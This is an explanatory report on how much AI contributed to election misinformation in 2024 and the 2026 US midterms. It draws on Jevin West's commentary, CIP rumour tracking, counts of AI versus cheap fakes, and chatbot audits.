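It is hard for viewers to know how skeptical to be, partly because the right amount of skepticism depends on how common fakes are, which they rarely know. Suppose a viewer judges videos as accurately as the participants in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues. If 10 of every 1,000 videos are fake, the viewer catches 5 of them and wrongly rejects about 248 real ones. If 500 are fake, the same viewer catches 250 and wrongly rejects 125 real ones. The viewer's habits do mostly harm in the first case but considerable good in the second.

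General warnings make people more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake. Grohmann and colleagues cite research by Luo and colleagues (2022) and van der Meer and colleagues (2023) suggesting that awareness of misinformation can make accurate information seem less credible too. The American experimenters acknowledged in their summary for Brookings that publicity about deepfakes can add to uncertainty and distrust. West and others who teach the public about deepfakes run this risk.

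Some of West's advice avoids this problem because it tells people to be suspicious of particular claims. He told KNKX that people should be more cautious when something provokes an emotional reaction or confirms what they already think, and summed up his approach as "Think more, share less." A Trump supporter who followed that advice would have paused over the claim that Harris had faked her crowd. Claims that something is fake need checking too, and checking them seems to help. When Schiff and colleagues followed a politician's false denial with a fact-check, the politician's small gain in support (0.08 standard deviations) almost disappeared.

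Some false claims of fakery are harder to check than Trump's. Dozens of cameras recorded the Detroit rally, but a private remark may have been recorded on only one phone.

Checking a picture also requires honest sources. In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. The official White House account then posted a realistic altered version in which she was crying. A White House spokesman answered the criticism by writing that the "memes will continue" (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*). David Rand, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, thought that calling the picture a meme was an attempt to pass it off as a joke. Michael Spikes, who studies news literacy at Northwestern University, said that such posts erode the trust people should have in the government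 to inform them accurately. Anyone who checked the picture against the White House account would have found the fake there, although comparing it with Noem's post would have exposed it.

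## After the vote: how much AI changed election misinformation

West seems never to have said publicly how much AI affected the 2024 election. He returned to the wider subject in 2025 in *Democracy*, a lesson from *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, his free online course with Bergstrom. They write that one person with a desktop computer can now fabricate a whole propaganda campaign, from news reports to readers' comments, for a few hundred dollars.

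Their main example predates chatbots. In 2017 the FCC received 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, a set of protections for internet users, and bots had sent most of them. The fakes were easy to find because many of the messages appeared thousands of times. A language model could now word every message differently. Propagandists already had volume in 2017, so AI adds variety, which makes a mass campaign hard to recognise. This warning is more precise than West's in 2023, which stressed speed, scale and cost.

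In 2023 West had also wanted ways to confirm that authors are who they claim to be. The course explains that if readers trust only authors who have proved their identity, people who can't safely do so, such as dissidents in Saudi Arabia, lose their audience. Bergstrom and West don't offer a solution. They fear that as fabricated text fills search results and the training data of later models, the public will lose any anchor to the truth, which they call "an existential risk to democracy".

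By 2026 West was also recommending AI as a defence against misinformation. "We should fight fire with fire," he said in a Knowable Magazine article, republished as Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*. He and his colleagues use language models to group social media posts that push the same misleading story and to summarise it. After the 2020 election, for example, the "stop the steal" posts included a real video of poll watchers being turned away from a polling station, but the video didn't show that officials later let them in. Fact-checkers can't answer every such post, but they may be able to answer the story behind them. If a rebuttal takes ten times as much work as a post, answering 1,000 posts separately takes as much work as writing 10,000 posts, while answering their common story once takes as much as writing ten. That saving depends on the people who saw the posts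 also seeing the answer.

### What the center tracked in 2024

West's colleagues at the CIP spent the autumn of 2024 tracking election rumours as they spread. *Being Sensemakers* (Tomson, Starbird and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 researchers worked in shifts, with undergraduates searching social media for new rumours and graduate students analysing them. The Center for an Informed Public (2024) limited the project to rumours about election processes and results, so most AI pictures of the candidates fell outside it.

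InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* described four rumours that the team followed, none of which needed AI. One began in April, when an X user found more than 200 voters registered at a single house in Seattle. The address was a typo in the state's database, and the correct one belonged to a housing charity that gives homeless people somewhere to register.

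Another rumour concerned the law that lets Americans abroad vote. On 23 September, Trump wrote that Democrats were "getting ready to CHEAT" by using it to get ballots without any check on citizenship. A student at the center logged the claim that day. Elon Musk later posted about the law, and the Republican National Committee sued to block overseas ballots in Michigan and North Carolina. Tomson and colleagues explain that the rumour was likely to spread because the law was obscure and technical and the claim fitted a familiar story about non-citizens voting.

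Both rumours started from something real, a database entry and a statute, which people misread or misrepresented. AI is good at fabricating evidence, but the people spreading these rumours already had evidence that looked convincing to their audience.

The center can't say what share of all election rumours involved AI. Around 2021 its researchers could download 100 million Twitter posts a day, but by October 2024 they could afford only about 10,000. Meta had also closed the tool they used to study Facebook. Joey Schafer, a graduate student on the team, said the old data had let them compare the sizes of different conversations. Kate Starbird had the impression that X had become more toxic, but told InvestigateWest she couldn't measure it.

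### The girl with the puppy

After Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, a picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread on X. Some of the posts drew millions of views, many from Republicans angry at the Biden administration's response to the storm. The girl did not exist, and Huo (2024) reported in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* that other users soon noticed malformed limbs and blurring, and that X attached a community note saying the picture was probably AI-generated.

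Some people then took it down, including Senator Mike Lee of Utah. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia, left it up. She wrote that she didn't know where the photo came from "and honestly, it doesn't matter", because it stood for the suffering of real people. Starbird had seen many others react the same way. "People don't want to be manipulated," she told InvestigateWest. "But they also don't want to recognize they've been manipulated."

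The episode complicates West's argument about the effort needed to correct fakes. Volunteers corrected this one quickly and easily, but the correction failed with people like Kremer because their anger at the government had never depended on the picture. Huo cites a study in which fact-checks of Trump changed Americans' beliefs about particular facts but not their opinion of him. A similar study in Australia, however, found that fact-checks did affect how people felt about politicians.

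Danielle Lee Tomson, who managed the CIP's rumour research, pointed to AI images that were not meant to deceive. Days before the vote, Trump's supporters were sharing one of him in a Pittsburgh Steelers jersey. She told GeekWire (2024) that everybody knew he did not play for the team, but the picture still gave his supporters a feeling of kinship, and "you can't fact-check a feeling". Watermarks and detection software don't help with such images, because viewers already know they are artificial.

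The feelings an image provokes can also hurt the person who shares it. Trump posted pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Swift later gave the AI images as one of her reasons for endorsing Harris.

### Counting the fakes

Several groups tried to count how much election misinformation AI had produced. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They counted a case as deceptive if someone meant to make viewers believe something false. Half of the cases, 39, were not deceptive. In 22 cases candidates or supporters had used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material, such as a speech translated into another language. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk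 to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

Kapoor and Narayanan classified cases by intent, so they counted a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's honest question among the half that were not deceptive. They accept that such answers do harm, and West calls them bullshit. Their figure therefore shows that half the known cases weren't lies, but it is a poor measure of how many were false.

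Fact-checkers recorded far less AI content than misinformation made with older methods. The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, catalogued known misinformation about the American election and found seven times as many cheap fakes, made without AI, as AI fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. The cheap fakes of 2024 included a video in which actors staged a hit-and-run and blamed it on Harris, and a clip of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi with the word "not" cut out, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated on its platforms.

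Journalists and monitoring groups came to similar conclusions. The main viral falsehoods about ballots and voting machines relied on written claims and on real images taken out of context, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Meedan (2024), a nonprofit whose partners ran tiplines for reporting rumours, also concluded that "time-tested tactics" had driven doubt. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), Microsoft's threat analysts reported in August 2024 that nearly all the propaganda groups they watched had tried AI content, but that many had since gone back to simpler tricks such as putting a trusted logo on a false story.

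### What the counts leave out

All these counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. They probably understate AI's share, because a good deepfake is harder to notice than a mislabelled photograph, which a fact-checker can often match to the original.

That error would have to be large for AI fakes to have been as common as cheap ones. The News Literacy Project would have had to be seven times as likely to catch a cheap fake as an AI fake. If it caught 70% of cheap fakes but only 35% of AI fakes, the true ratio would be 3.5 to one instead of seven to one. With Meta's figure, fact-checkers would have had to be about 100 times as likely to catch misinformation made without AI. Missed deepfakes could easily change the numbers, but they are unlikely to reverse the ranking. The opposite mistake also happens. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had listed a video with a hired actor as AI-generated.

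Counting items also ignores how many people saw each one, so a deepfake with 50 viewers counts as much as the widely shared image of the girl with the puppy. The counts are least reliable for text, because people are less likely to inspect a machine-written comment that looks like any other than a fake video of a candidate. Bergstrom and West also expect most of the damage to come from text.

Local elections are another gap. The Atlantic Council warned that races lower on the ballot might be less resilient than the presidential contest because the national media watch them less closely. For the same reason, a fake in a county race is less likely to be recorded in a database. Kapoor and Narayanan say their account applies best to close, polarised contests between parties with similar means of reaching voters. Many local races don't fit that description.

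Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* makes the broadest case that the fears were overblown. It compares predictions such as a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay argue that other influences overshadowed AI, whether it was used to make deepfakes or to target advertising at voters. A fake has to compete with everything voters in a presidential race already hear from the candidates, the parties, the news media and their friends.

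Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions did not come true, but says it is just as rash to declare that "political misinformation is not an AI problem", a phrase from the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. It argues that nobody has enough data for a firm conclusion either way. The CIP's experience supports this, since a team that can download only 10,000 posts a day could miss a great deal.

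The Abundance Institute, a think tank, collected 42 weeks of data and found no evidence that AI had harmed the election's process or outcome (*Part V*). In *How tech impacted “the information environment” of the 2024 election* (Gross, 2024), however, an election technology expert said that AI, social media and a network of influencers had helped to spread propaganda in the final weeks. Both can be true, because propaganda can spread widely without changing a result. Simon and Altay have the better evidence on the large national contests of 2024, but Brookings is right that the data on local races and on text are too limited.

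### Whether deepfakes persuade more

In the Washington University experiments mentioned earlier, deepfake videos fooled people no more than other forms of disinformation did, which suggests that AI fakes did not make up for their small number by being unusually persuasive. If AI fakes and cheap fakes also reached audiences of the same size, then with seven cheap fakes for every AI fake, AI would account for one-eighth of the people deceived. That share could change if one fake of either kind was seen far more widely than the rest.

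AI may persuade people more through conversation than through pictures. In a 2024 study in *Science*, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their minds. Their belief fell by 20% on average. *Science* has since alerted readers to problems with the data, and the researchers have submitted corrected data and report that the results stand. Thomas Costello, who co-led the study, told Gavi's readers that factual argument works if somebody spends enough time on it, and chatbots can argue for as long as it takes.

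The chatbot in that study argued for the truth, so the result mainly supports West's hope of fighting fire with fire. But a propagandist could instruct a chatbot to argue for falsehoods in thousands of private conversations, which no database of deepfakes would record. The study did not test whether false arguments work as well as true ones, and a chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it.

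### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in the next national election. Etzioni estimated spending on AI-generated ads at $137 million, and there were also synthetic influencers, online personalities who aren't real people. The spending figure is weak evidence of deception, since an advertiser may use AI only to save the cost of a film crew. As of late October, Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case of AI misleading voters.

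By then there was a clearer example of the flood West had predicted. In August, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described channels that used AI to make up stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states. The channels were drawing huge audiences, and YouTube was struggling to keep up. YouTube had removed 11,337 videos under its misinformation policies in the last quarter of 2025, but those policies cover only content with a serious risk of egregious harm, so they may not cover an invented story about a failing city.

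These channels fit part of each side's argument. As West expected, cheap production let the owners publish in bulk. But the stories probably appealed most to viewers who already thought badly of Democratic states, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict.

AI-generated text was also a problem. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fake news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write the stories, and legitimate outlets had published some of them, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

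This case challenges the view that AI makes content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. Real editors distributed the stories at no charge because the articles and biographies were convincing. But the operation did not target only American voters, and there is no measure of how many people read or believed the stories. OpenAI caught the operatives because they used its product. It could not have monitored them this way if they had run an openly released model on their own computers.

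Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracies, such as rigged voting machines. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves, and in October some would still produce fake election images. A chatbot could therefore help a voter who took West's advice to check a suspicious claim if the claim was an old rumour, but would be very little help if it was a new image.

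Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that only 8% of American adults had told the Pew Research Center they used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which found that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were right about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Accuracy was lower in Spanish. If everyone in that 8% had asked one such question, between one adult in 250 and one in 150 would have received a wrong answer. That is a small share of the country, but it could matter in a close local race, particularly one with many Spanish-speaking voters.

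Election officials share West's greatest worry. Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented survey data showing that they were mainly concerned about whether AI's election content was accurate and whether it would undermine public trust. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026) that misinformation had led to a growing number of violent threats against officials, partly because AI supported false conspiracy theories. He did not say how much AI contributed, and officials were already receiving such threats after the 2020 election, before chatbots reached the public.
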